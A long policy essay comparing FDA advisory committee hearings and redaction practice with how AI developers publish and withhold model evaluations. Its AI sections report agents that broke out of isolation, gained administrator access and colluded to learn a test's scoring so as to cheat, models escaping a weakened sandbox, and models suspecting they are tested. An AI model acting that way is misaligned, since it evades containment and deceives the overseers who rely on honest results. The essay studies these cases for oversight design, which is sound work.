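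Genentech asked to keep Avastin's approval for breast cancer while it ran another trial. After a two-day hearing in June 2011, the committee voted 6 to 0 against the company on every question, and Commissioner Margaret Hamburg withdrew the approval that November. Avastin stayed on the market for other cancers, so doctors could still prescribe it for breast cancer.

The second case concerned Makena, a drug intended to prevent premature birth. FDA had approved it in 2011, but a later trial of about 1,700 women found no benefit. In October 2019, a committee voted 9 to 7 for withdrawal, and FDA's drug center proposed it a year later. The manufacturer, Covis, argued that the women in the second trial were at lower risk than those in the first, so the drug might still help some high-risk patients. At a three-day hearing in October 2022, the committee voted 14 to 1 against keeping Makena on the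 market. FDA withdrew it in April 2023.

| Product | Formal start | Advice after the hearing | Final decision | Time from start to decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspartame | Notice of hearing, June 1979 | Board recommended withdrawing approval | Commissioner allowed sales, July 1981 | 25 months |
| Avastin for breast cancer | Proposed withdrawal, December 2010 | 6 to 0 against the company | Approval withdrawn, November 2011 | 11 months |
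| Makena | Proposed withdrawal, October 2020 | 14 to 1 against the company | Approval withdrawn, April 2023 | 30 months |

The committee's vote on Makena was much more lopsided after the hearing than in 2019. The direct debate between FDA and Covis may have persuaded some members, but the two committees had different members and considered different questions. In 2019, members could choose to leave the drug on sale while the company ran a new trial.

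The delay mattered because Makena remained on the market while the dispute continued. A fuller, trial-type hearing can take longer. FDA's veterinary center proposed to ban the antibiotic enrofloxacin in poultry in October 2000. The final decision came in July 2005, after cross-examination before an administrative law judge.

Congress shortened the procedure for withdrawing accelerated approvals in December 2022. A company still gets notice, a meeting with FDA and a written appeal, and the public can comment. But FDA now has to consult an advisory committee only if the company asks and no committee has already advised on the withdrawal. FDA first used the new process on the cancer drug Pepaxto and finished about seven months after proposing withdrawal. Patients benefit from faster removal of drugs that don't work, but neither FDA nor the company has to answer the other's questions in public.

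Even the old hearings were seriously limited as adversarial review, because they took place only after an FDA center had decided that a drug should come off the market. If the center wanted to keep a doubtful drug on the market, there was no hearing at which anyone could argue against it.

### How often FDA agrees with its committees

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) compared committee votes with FDA's later decisions for 376 voting meetings on drugs, devices and other medical products from 2008 to 2015. FDA's final action differed from the committee's advice 22% of the time. FDA was stricter than the committee in three-quarters of those cases and more lenient in the rest. FDA disagreed with the committee more often when the committee was divided.

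*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers 409 meetings of drug committees from 2010 to 2021. FDA's actions matched 88% of 298 votes on approvals, withdrawals and safety measures. FDA approved new drugs 97% of the time when a committee voted for them and 33% of the time when it voted against them.

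The studies seem to conflict on whether FDA is stricter or more lenient than its advisers. In the first, FDA was stricter in most disagreements, but in the second it almost never rejected a new drug that they had supported. The first study included devices and more types of decision. The second also followed the drugs until November 2022, so a drug that FDA initially rejected after a favorable vote and approved two years later would count as agreement. It would count as disagreement if FDA approved a drug on better evidence after a negative vote, even if the committee would have changed its mind too.

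BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* reports more recent figures from the investment bank Jefferies. The bank found that FDA went against its advisers on three of seven votes in 2025, or 43%, compared with 16% from 2020 to 2024. FDA approved two drugs that committees had opposed and rejected one that a committee had supported. Seven votes are too few to establish a change, because even if the chance of disagreement had stayed at 16%, there would be about a 9% chance of three or more disagreements in seven votes.

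### Why agreement does not prove influence

A committee and FDA can agree because they have read the same evidence. Suppose FDA had reached a final decision on each of 50 drugs before the committees met. If the committees independently reached the same conclusion about 44 of those drugs, the agreement rate would be 88%, even though the meetings had not influenced FDA's decisions.

FDA can also influence the committee's vote. Members read FDA's briefing document and hear its reviewers before they vote, so a firm negative review may lead to a negative vote. FDA also writes the questions and recruits most of the members. To measure the committee's effect, a researcher would have to know what FDA would have done without the meeting. The briefing document is only a rough guide to that, because it gives the reviewers' view and someone more senior may make the final decision.

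A committee meeting can affect FDA's decision even when the agency rejects the committee's advice. FDA might approve a drug the committee voted against but add a warning or require another trial because of something a member said. Comparing votes with approvals misses those changes.

### FDA chooses most of the questions

These studies can cover only the products that FDA sent to a committee. A 2007 law requires the agency to consult a committee before it approves any drug with a new active ingredient, or to explain in its decision letter why it didn't. The explanation can be brief, for instance that the application raised no difficult questions, so the law has done little to limit FDA's discretion.

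FDA has increasingly chosen not to consult its advisory committees. Daval and colleagues found that drug committees met 50 times in 2012 but only 18 times in each of 2020 and 2021. Meetings with a vote on a new drug fell from 26 in 2012 to 8 in 2021. The share of newly approved drugs that had gone to a committee fell from 55% in 2010 to 6% in 2021. The pandemic disrupted 2020 and 2021, but it can't explain so large a drop from a decade earlier.

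A change in how often FDA agrees with its advisory committees may reflect which cases it sends them rather than how much weight it gives their advice. The agreement rate may fall if FDA sends only its hardest cases, and it may rise if FDA avoids meetings that might embarrass it.

### The break in drug meetings

The total number of FDA committee meetings fell by 65% from 2024 to 2025, according to Fierce Biotech. In July 2025, a committee voted 10 to 1 that the makers of Rexulti, an antipsychotic, had not shown that it worked for post-traumatic stress disorder. FDA rejected that use in September. No committee met about another drug application until April 30, 2026, although the vaccine committee met twice on matters such as choosing flu strains for the coming seasons.

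The officials who cut the meetings gave several reasons. Marty Makary, the Commissioner from spring 2025, was mainly concerned about industry influence. That April, he restricted drug company employees from serving on committees, to "restore impeccable integrity" to the process. George Tidmarsh, then head of FDA's drug center, said in September that he was considering ending meetings on individual drugs. He called them redundant and objected to the work they created for companies and FDA. He later seemed to retreat from this, and left the agency in November. In the anonymous briefing of March 2026, the official identified as Vinay Prasad also objected to the cost and delay.

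Tidmarsh's concern about the work that the briefing documents require is fair, but a meeting is redundant only if FDA would have heard the same criticisms anyway and the public had no use for hearing them. In McKenzie's *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial*, the regulatory consultant Steven Grossman argues that if people think FDA got an approval wrong, they can often find out why in the committee transcript.

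Some of the decline may be due to staff shortages and changes of leadership rather than anyone's opinion of committees. An agency insider told BioSpace that a meeting on four cancer drugs in May 2025 was chaotic, partly because a hiring freeze had kept FDA from recruiting temporary members who knew the diseases. Kristina Capiak, a management consultant quoted by McKenzie, also points to repeated changes of leadership. By April 2026, the drug center had its fifth head in 16 months. Meetings take months to plan, so they are easy to drop when staff are short and priorities keep changing.

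In the summer of 2025, FDA tried another format, holding "expert panels" on antidepressants in pregnancy and on hormone therapy for menopause. Medical experts criticized both as one-sided. Advisory committees are supposed to prevent this by having a balanced membership and by having the sponsor face FDA's reviewers.

### The return of the meetings and what FDA did next

Drug meetings resumed on April 30, 2026, with two AstraZeneca products. The committee opposed camizestrant. It supported Truqap for a type of prostate cancer by 7 to 1, with one abstention (AstraZeneca, *TRUQAP® (capivasertib) recommended by FDA Advisory Committee*).

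Prasad left the agency that week, and Makary left soon afterwards. Their temporary successors wanted more meetings. Nicholas Richardson, a former FDA official, told BioSpace that the July meetings on deramiocel and RP1 resulted directly from this change. He named Kyle Diamantas, the acting Commissioner, and Karim Mikhail, the acting head of the biologics center, as supporters of the committees. Diamantas later praised committees for bringing "independent expertise and rigorous scrutiny" to fast-changing areas of science.

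| Product | Committee vote in 2026 | Later decision |
|---|---|---|
| Camizestrant | 6 to 3 that benefit was not shown | Accelerated approval, September |
| Truqap | 7 to 1 in favor, one abstention | Approved, June |
| Deramiocel | 9 to 3 that effectiveness was not shown | Rejected, November |
| RP1 | 10 to 3 that results were evaluable and meaningful | Accelerated approval, August |

On this simple count, FDA followed the committee on three of the four products. The exception was camizestrant. After the committee's negative vote, AstraZeneca submitted more analyses at FDA's request, and the agency postponed its decision so it could review them, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA delays ruling on AstraZeneca’s breast cancer drug after negative adcomm vote*. When it gave the drug accelerated approval, FDA (2026) acknowledged that nobody had yet confirmed that switching early helped patients,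 which was the committee's main doubt, and it ordered further studies. FDA accepted the criticism but decided that the drug could be sold before the answer was known.

The committee seems more likely to have changed the outcome in the RP1 approval. FDA had rejected the drug twice, and its reviewers wrote days before the meeting that the trial data were "not interpretable". The committee disagreed, though one member who voted yes called the data "messy". FDA approved the drug a week later, according to BioSpace's *Third time’s the charm for Replimune as melanoma drug earns FDA greenlight*. But the agency's leadership had changed since the second rejection in April. Mikhail may already have wanted to approve the drug, in which case the vote gave him support against his own reviewers.

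FDA decided a different question about deramiocel from the one it had put to the committee. After losing the vote on heart disease, Capricor asked for approval based on arm function. BioSpace's *Capricor’s Duchenne therapy has new life after FDA grants 3-month extension* reports that FDA took three more months to review additional data. It rejected the therapy in November. FDA said an inspection had found unauthorized changes to the statistical plan and violations of blinding, the rules that keep researchers and patients from knowing who got the real treatment. Capricor denies that anyone manipulated the data and says an audit it commissioned supports its position.

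The deramiocel case also shows how much depends on whether FDA holds a meeting. FDA had planned one before it first rejected the therapy in July 2025, but Prasad reportedly canceled it, according to BioSpace's *Capricor’s regulatory odyssey for DMD cell therapy hits second FDA rejection*. That meeting might have exposed the dispute over the company's evidence a year sooner, but it could not have settled questions about the later trial, which did not yet have results.

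### Choosing the panel

FDA can also influence the advice by choosing who gives it. Shortly before the July meetings, Richardson noted that the cell and gene therapy committee had only four standing members. Twelve people voted on deramiocel and 13 on RP1, so at least eight of the voters on deramiocel and nine on RP1 were temporary members. Temporary members may know the disease well, but they don't build up experience together. The agency could also name them as late as two days before each meeting, which left outsiders little time to check their expertise or conflicts.

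Peter Pitts, who once oversaw FDA's committees, warned in the same BioSpace article that filling every seat is different from finding the right people. He welcomed the return of the meetings but said treating them as a formality would be "a huge mistake."

Selection caused a bigger dispute over a panel on peptides, short chains of amino acids that some people inject to try to lose weight or heal injuries. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. wanted to make them easier to get, but FDA had restricted several of them three years earlier because of safety concerns. On July 23 and 24, 2026, FDA's committee on pharmacy compounding considered whether pharmacies should be allowed to use seven of them in custom-made medicines.

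Weeks before the meeting, Perrone (2026) reported in *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals* that the agency had picked members who publicly favored the products. Supporters of peptides could have a legitimate place on the panel, since promoting a treatment is different from having a financial stake in it and FDA's rules call for a balance of viewpoints. But the Commissioner or a designee selects the members (Mondaq, *FDA Advisory Committee Voted Yes On Six Peptides. Now What?*, 2026), so the agency's leaders can choose advisers who are likely to support a policy they already favor.

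FDA's scientific staff opposed adding any of the seven, but the committee backed six. After the first day's votes, *An FDA Committee Just Voted in Favor of Peptides* (Semuels, 2026) described the committee's support despite staff opposition as highly unusual. RAPS's *FDA advisory committee backs two controversial peptides* reports that two of the votes in favor were 8 to 6 with one abstention. If one supporter had voted no, each would have ended in a 7 to 7 tie, so a small change in membership could have altered the result.

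The vote mattered because the law requires FDA to consult this committee before it proposes adding to the list of substances that pharmacies may use. On October 28, without waiting for that process, FDA's parent department, the Department of Health and Human Services, announced that it would not take action against pharmacies and doctors who compounded the six peptides under certain conditions. According to National Law Review's *Peptides* (2026), these include using a manufacturer registered with FDA and reporting serious side effects. The policy did not add the peptides to the list or approve them.

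It covered the same six peptides that the committee had backed, although FDA had not yet acted on the advice to add them to the list. Kennedy had supported wider access before the panel met, so this overlap may not mean that the committee changed his mind. The vote may still have helped him overrule FDA's scientists.

### Recruiting new members

On September 30, FDA announced a nationwide recruitment drive that could make panels less dependent on last-minute appointments. In two notices, it sought scientific and technical members who can interpret complex data, and consumer representatives, to fill vacancies in fields from cancer to medical devices. More applicants would give FDA a better choice, but it would still make most of the appointments, and it did not promise any particular number of meetings.

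Sara Brenner was then named acting commissioner again. On December 1, Gardner (2026) reported in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* that some analysts expected FDA to have no permanent head for the rest of President Trump's term. Brenner has almost as much freedom as Makary had to decide which products go before a committee, so she could continue the meetings that Diamantas favored or let them lapse again.

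## What AI developers publish, withhold and show to outside reviewers

AI companies already prepare something like the complete and public versions of an FDA briefing document. In August 2026, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published a redacted Risk Report. It gave a private version to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and investigates their failures, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic chose the redactions itself, whereas an FDA sponsor can only propose redactions, which the agency can refuse.

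### The published documents

Anthropic issues a system card with each new model and expects to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The cards mainly assess whether a model has potentially dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic says the Risk Reports go further.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers making known weapons, and CB-2 covers making novel ones. Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It explains that Opus 5.5 still had several weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2 for an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and that these limit Opus 5.5's ability to replace scarce human experts.

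OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on September 3, also plainly states the company's main finding that GPT-6 Astra reached its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

A panel could easily understand both conclusions but would need the underlying results to test them. It would also need to know which version of the system card it was reading. In the weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI (2026) corrected the card's health-test scores from an evaluation it had misconfigured, noted that it had updated some alignment tests, and added two appendices. Outside experts can't prepare for a hearing if the document changes while they are reading it, even if the changes improve it. FDA avoids this problem by refusing new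 material from a sponsor after deciding on the redactions.

### Four reasons for withholding part of an evaluation

Developers and evaluators have at least four different reasons to keep part of an evaluation private.

**Danger to others.** While OpenAI was testing Astra, the model found and used two previously unknown software flaws, according to the Michael Dukakis Institute. OpenAI said it was reporting them to the software's maintainers. Publishing the details first would have let anyone attack the software's users before a fix was ready. This danger shrinks once users have installed the fix, so a developer could release the details later. Instructions for making a pathogen would stay dangerous for much longer.

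**Security of the developer's own systems.** In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out long tasks with software tools) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also gained administrator permissions on some of OpenAI's computers. A complete account of how the agents did this could help another intruder, at least until OpenAI had fixed every weakness.

**Commercial secrecy.** When METR investigated the same incident, OpenAI let it publish only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' written reasoning, "for IP reasons". Competitors might learn from such text how OpenAI trains its models, even if the text would not help an attacker.

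**Keeping test questions unseen.** A model can do well on a test because the questions were in its training data. In November 2025, Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, which had said that the company trained on only the public training portion of ARC-AGI-1, a puzzle test. The training data also included puzzles from the public test portion. Because the test's organizers had kept some puzzles back, Anthropic could replace its chart of public test scores with results from a semi-private set on which it had not trained.

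Of the reasons AI developers have for withholding information, only commercial secrecy matches FDA's categories for company information. Publishing a test question, for example, can spoil the test even if the question has no commercial value.

A developer can also have two reasons for a single deletion. In November 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal of evidence about how AI was speeding up the company's research. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he called the information commercially sensitive and said it could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks. Both reasons may be sincere, but the second could justify hiding almost any successful research method, and hiding these methods also protects Anthropic's lead. A reviewer would therefore need to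 know which reason applied to each passage.

### A biology exercise

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, along with a more heavily safeguarded version of the same model called Fable 5.2. The system card describes an exercise in which people worked with Mythos on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the card, quotes the main results:

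- Graders estimated that it would have taken 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without Mythos, up from 8.4 days for those produced with Opus 5.5.
- Thirteen of 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario, and 14 of 16 in the rare-earth scenario, said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.
- No report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

Anthropic also found that the model overestimated how new its ideas were and cited only loosely relevant literature. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2.

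This is a fair amount of information, and none of it would help anyone make a weapon. An outside statistician could point out that 16 people is a small group and that both comparisons with unaided work are estimates. Participants may be poor judges of what they could have done alone. To measure the difference, Anthropic would need similar teams to attempt the same scenarios without the model.

The time savings look large, but the graders doubted that the plans would work, so whether the model is close to CB-2 depends on how much weight Anthropic gives each measure. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of the threshold but objects that Anthropic doesn't make clear what higher number would have crossed it. If a company doesn't set that number in advance, it can decide that each new result is still acceptable.

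The threshold also affects which evidence matters. According to MCNAIR, which reviewed Anthropic's finding on Mythos 5.1, the company already treats several of its models as able to give significant help with known weapons to people with basic technical training. The remaining question is whether a model can substitute for expert researchers or greatly speed up their work. A quiz on textbook biology would provide little evidence of that, so a panel would need to see realistic tasks, which are also the most likely to contain hazardous details.

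### Cybersecurity scores

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.2 could find 1,829 software vulnerabilities that others had already found and published. The model found 89.6% of them, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards switched off, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The difference is about 150 vulnerabilities.

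The sample is large and the score is easy to interpret, but the comparison is with another model, so a panel can't tell from it how long a skilled person would need to find the same flaws. All the flaws had been published, so a reviewer would also want to know how many of their descriptions were in the model's training data. Finding a known flaw is also different from finding a new one or using a flaw to break into a defended system.

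OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on a test called ExploitBench and 42.4% on a harder one called ExploitGym, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A perfect score can't show how far the model's ability exceeds the test. The lower score may understate Astra's ability. In ExploitGym, a model has to break into a target program by using a specified flaw, but METR found that some tasks were impossible because the flaw could not be used that way. If 20 of 100 tasks were impossible, a model that solved 42 would have solved more than half of the possible ones. Readers therefore need to know whether OpenAI removed the impossible tasks before it tested Astra.

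Some cybersecurity results can show that models have improved without revealing technical details, such as how a model escaped its test environment. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from everything else. Most of the more than 1,800 scenarios could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

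But the new models were also more likely than other recent Claude models to express suspicion that they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes it harder to predict how they will behave in ordinary use. A panel that saw only the fall from 39% to 3.1% could easily draw too strong a conclusion.

### A reporting standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) proposes a checklist of 28 criteria, in six categories, for reports on chemical and biological tests of AI models, and includes model examples of good reporting. It argues that developers often publish too little for third parties to vouch for an evaluation's quality.

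The first version of STREAM covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method. It doesn't directly apply to an exercise like the one with Mythos 5.2, where teams of people worked with the model, but the same approach would help there. Anthropic could publish how it recruited the participants, how the graders reached their estimates, how often they disagreed, and what result would have changed its conclusion, without describing the scenarios in any detail.

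A developer can handle a benchmark with dangerous questions in much the same way. It can publish the number of questions, the qualifications of the people who wrote them, the scoring rules and the scores of human experts, while keeping the questions private. Outsiders would still need someone they trust to read the questions and judge whether they are any good.

*STREAM* is also useful for comparing companies. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied it to three model reports from spring 2025, before the standard came out. The paper notes that several developers already share many details with outside bodies such as government AI institutes. It argues that fuller public reporting would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements. Even very good reviewers at those bodies can miss things that a specialist elsewhere would notice.

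### Outsiders who test models before release

METR, Frontier Design and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. Outside testers like these can run their own tests, which a reader of the system card cannot do.

Outside reviewers may be testing a different version from the one the public gets. According to Mowshowitz, METR received an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. That difference makes METR's test more cautious, but testing a weaker version could have given false reassurance.

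Some evaluators publish their own results. SecureBio, which tests models' knowledge of biology, examined two pre-release versions of one model and ran the later one on four benchmarks. On a virology test, it scored higher than every other model SecureBio had tested. On two other tests, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 had declined to answer between 35% and 90% of the questions, and both scored higher than the new model once SecureBio corrected for these refusals.

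Without this correction, a score can understate what a model knows. If a model refuses 80 of 100 questions and gets 18 of the other 20 right, its raw score is 18%, but it was right on 90% of the questions it answered. The low score may show that the safeguards work, but it doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge, which someone who got around the safeguards could obtain.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

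The investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows in detail what access an outside reviewer can get and on what terms. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days on OpenAI's premises before METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on August 26, 2026.

METR agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself contributed. The agreement did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its systems had been compromised, or whether its investigation and planned fixes were adequate. METR could therefore explain much of what the agents had done but couldn't judge OpenAI's response.

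METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. It could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems itself. It also could not question the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

METR's team originally had two days and about 285 transcripts, the records of what each agent did and wrote. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of the break-in, which could miss agents that had joined in earlier or declined to take part. In its draft reports, METR pointed out these gaps. OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a broader search, including some from the first set.

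METR then checked whether anything important was still missing. It took a random sample of 100 messages that the agents had sent one another, looked for the transcript in which each was written, and concluded that its transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the messages. A panel reviewing an AI evaluation could ask for the same kind of check, because a developer that controls which records reviewers receive can mislead them without deleting anything from those records.

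OpenAI had agreed from the start that METR could publish the general scope and terms of the investigation, but OpenAI could redact anything else that was not already public. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. In the public report, METR put its paraphrases in curly brackets to distinguish them from the agents' own words. It also replaced part of one agent's name and left out some figures. METR stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted.

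The published report still disclosed a lot. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They mostly seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. The report came out less than seven weeks after the attack.

Two weaknesses would matter for any similar review. First, the transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyze them. It used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the incident. METR caught the analysis agents making mistakes and could not rule out that they had lied. Second, METR depends on companies inviting it in. To its credit, it acknowledged that it had been aware it might discourage future invitations, and that this had affected some of its drafting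 and redaction decisions, though it stood by its conclusions. A reviewer with a legal right to the records would not face that pressure.

On July 28, the day before METR and OpenAI agreed on the seven questions, METR called for broader investigations that would also cover the causes of such behavior in a model's training and whether the planned fixes would work. According to The Decoder, METR accepted that these could take weeks or months, and it suggested shorter ones to establish the basic facts quickly. An FDA committee usually votes on the day it meets, so it would be poorly suited to carrying out either type of investigation, though it could discuss the findings.

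### When the best evidence is redacted

METR's next review, from August 12 to October 29, 2026, took much longer and gave the public less evidence. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic gave METR data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let it interview staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but was very uncertain about that share.

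Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR says it kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These disclosures resemble FDA's practice of marking each deletion, but no official had checked whether Anthropic's redactions were justified.

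One of the signs Anthropic watches for is a sustained doubling of its pace of development because of AI. In its September system card for Opus 5.5, it reported that it had not seen one. METR's estimate of the speedup is close enough to a doubling for the details to matter. The two findings may be compatible, since METR attributed only part of the speedup to AI and its data included newer models, but nobody else can tell because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that would help.

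Even so, the review produced a public disagreement. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. If METR had not had access to the private version, the public would have had only Anthropic's view.

### The promised embedded evaluators

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to match the commitment.

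McCandlish said that METR's November review had begun well before that promise and was separate from it. In his statement of November 5, he described the embedded evaluators as part of Anthropic's commitments and gave no date for them to start. He said METR's work showed why embedded evaluators were a good idea, because reviewers with more access can form a clearer picture.

Evaluators embedded at a company for months could solve the problem of short visits, because they would know which records exist and could ask for them by name. But they could also become too close to the people they are checking, as critics said of FDA and Biogen. And if the company keeps an unlimited right to redact, the longer access may not produce much more public evidence.

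### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The largest developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers may redact information where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws.

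These grounds cover the first three reasons for withholding. The act has no separate ground for keeping test questions unseen, but it requires only summaries, so developers don't have to publish the questions.

A developer that redacts something must describe the nature of the redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for it allows. It must also keep the original for five years. A company could comply by writing, for example, that it had removed two pages of laboratory instructions from a biology test to protect public safety. The main weakness compared with FDA's procedure is that the developer decides for itself what qualifies for redaction. No official reviews the deletions before publication, and the public has no committee meeting at which to question them.

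New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 let developers redact their published safety plans to protect public safety, trade secrets and privacy, among other things, but gave state officials the right to see a much fuller copy. Legislators amended the act in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, distinguishes more sharply between what the regulator sees and what the public sees. Companies that sign its safety chapter give the EU's AI Office a full report on each model that poses a systemic risk. They publish only a summary, and only where this is needed to assess or reduce such risks. They may leave out of the summary sensitive commercial information and anything that would undermine their safety or security measures. The code doesn't require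 them to explain each omission to the public, so readers of a European summary may learn less about what is missing than readers of a Californian report.

Illinois's SB 315 adds audits, in which an auditor can compare a developer's claims with records the public never sees. None of the redaction rules allows this. But how much the public learns from an audit depends on what the auditor may publish, as it did with METR.

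### Private evidence before a parliament

A legislature can also question a developer. On October 6, 2026, an Australian parliamentary hearing dealt with an OpenAI agent. Parliamentary committees in Australia normally take evidence in public but may hear it in private. People who disclose evidence heard in private without permission can go to prison.

A Senate committee must give witnesses the chance to ask for a private session and invite them to explain why. If it refuses, it must tell them its reasons. The rules don't limit the grounds for these requests, so a company could ask to describe a dangerous method in private without having to call it a trade secret.

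An AI developer giving private evidence to a Senate committee would have less assurance of confidentiality than a sponsor has in a closed FDA session, because the committee can later publish the evidence. The committee must warn witnesses of this before they give private evidence. This power lets a committee release evidence once the danger has passed, but it could also make a developer reluctant to volunteer details that would remain hazardous for years.

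## Whether public review suits AI evaluations with hazardous details

No responsible public hearing could include working instructions for carrying out a cyberattack or making a pathogen. But outsiders can judge much of an evaluation without those instructions, if they know who took the test, what result would have counted as dangerous and how the developer reached its conclusion. A review with open and closed parts could suit AI evaluations, provided the government has a clear legal ground for closing the part that covers hazardous details. Other common objections, such as the shortage of time and the lack of agreed measures, apply to closed reviews too.

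### Four options and who supports them

People who want outside scrutiny of frontier models favor four broad arrangements, which differ mainly in who sees the hazardous details and what everyone else learns.

| Option | Who sees the hazardous details | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Public hearings within an approval system | The regulator's staff | A hearing before the decision, on whatever is safe to publish |
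| Review with open and closed parts | The regulator's staff and a committee | A hearing before the decision, with some results in code |
| Closed review by a government institute | The institute's staff | A published summary |
| Private audit without hearings | The auditor | Whatever the law or the contract lets the auditor publish |

Some supporters of an approval system for AI have studied FDA. *Safe before sale* (2023), a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain, draws on interviews with 20 experts and compares the most capable AI models with FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices. It recommends an approval gate, a point that a developer can't pass until a regulator accepts its evidence that the model is safe. The regulator would not have to prove that the model was dangerous. The institute worries that regulators will rely too heavily on industry for expertise, and it wants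 independent experts and people affected by AI to take part, for instance through "a jury of members of the public".

*Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), by the American research group AI Now Institute, is more cautious about borrowing from FDA. It discusses four practical problems: defining the AI market, giving a regulator enough power, defending that power in court and preventing industry capture. *Certified Safe* (2024) urges "earnest consideration" of an approval system but lists work that should come first.

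Some members of Congress want to go further. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 to ban superintelligence and require a new federal department to approve other advanced models before deployment. Representative Pramila Jayapal has outlined a plan under which high-risk systems would have to be shown to be safe in isolated government facilities. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that she would also put a union representative and a public-interest advocate on each company's board. These seats would give outsiders representation within the company but not a public hearing.

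Nobody is known to have proposed FDA-style advisory committee hearings for AI models. The Ada Lovelace Institute comes closest, because it describes the committees as part of FDA's review and wants more public participation. But the 16 recommendations in its executive summary don't include a public committee meeting. Most of the debate about an "FDA for AI" is about the agency's power to refuse a product, and little of it is about how the agency hears evidence.

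The split review's public hearing also has no advocate, though some experts support different levels of disclosure. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) propose unclassified ratings for everyone, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of what the model can do. They want the government to settle these levels before the first classified finding, because national security restrictions tend to expand when nobody has defined them. Under their plan, the public would see the rating, but there would be no meeting where anyone could question it. FDA's coded presentations show how such a meeting could work.

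Supporters of closed government review argue that only the government has the necessary secrets and clearances. Representative Josh Gottheimer says outside testing organizations can help the government but can't replace it, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His American AI Security Act, introduced in November 2026 with Representative Mike Lawler, would have the National Security Agency review models for serious cyber, chemical, biological and radiological threats before release. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider it the strongest of three recent proposals.

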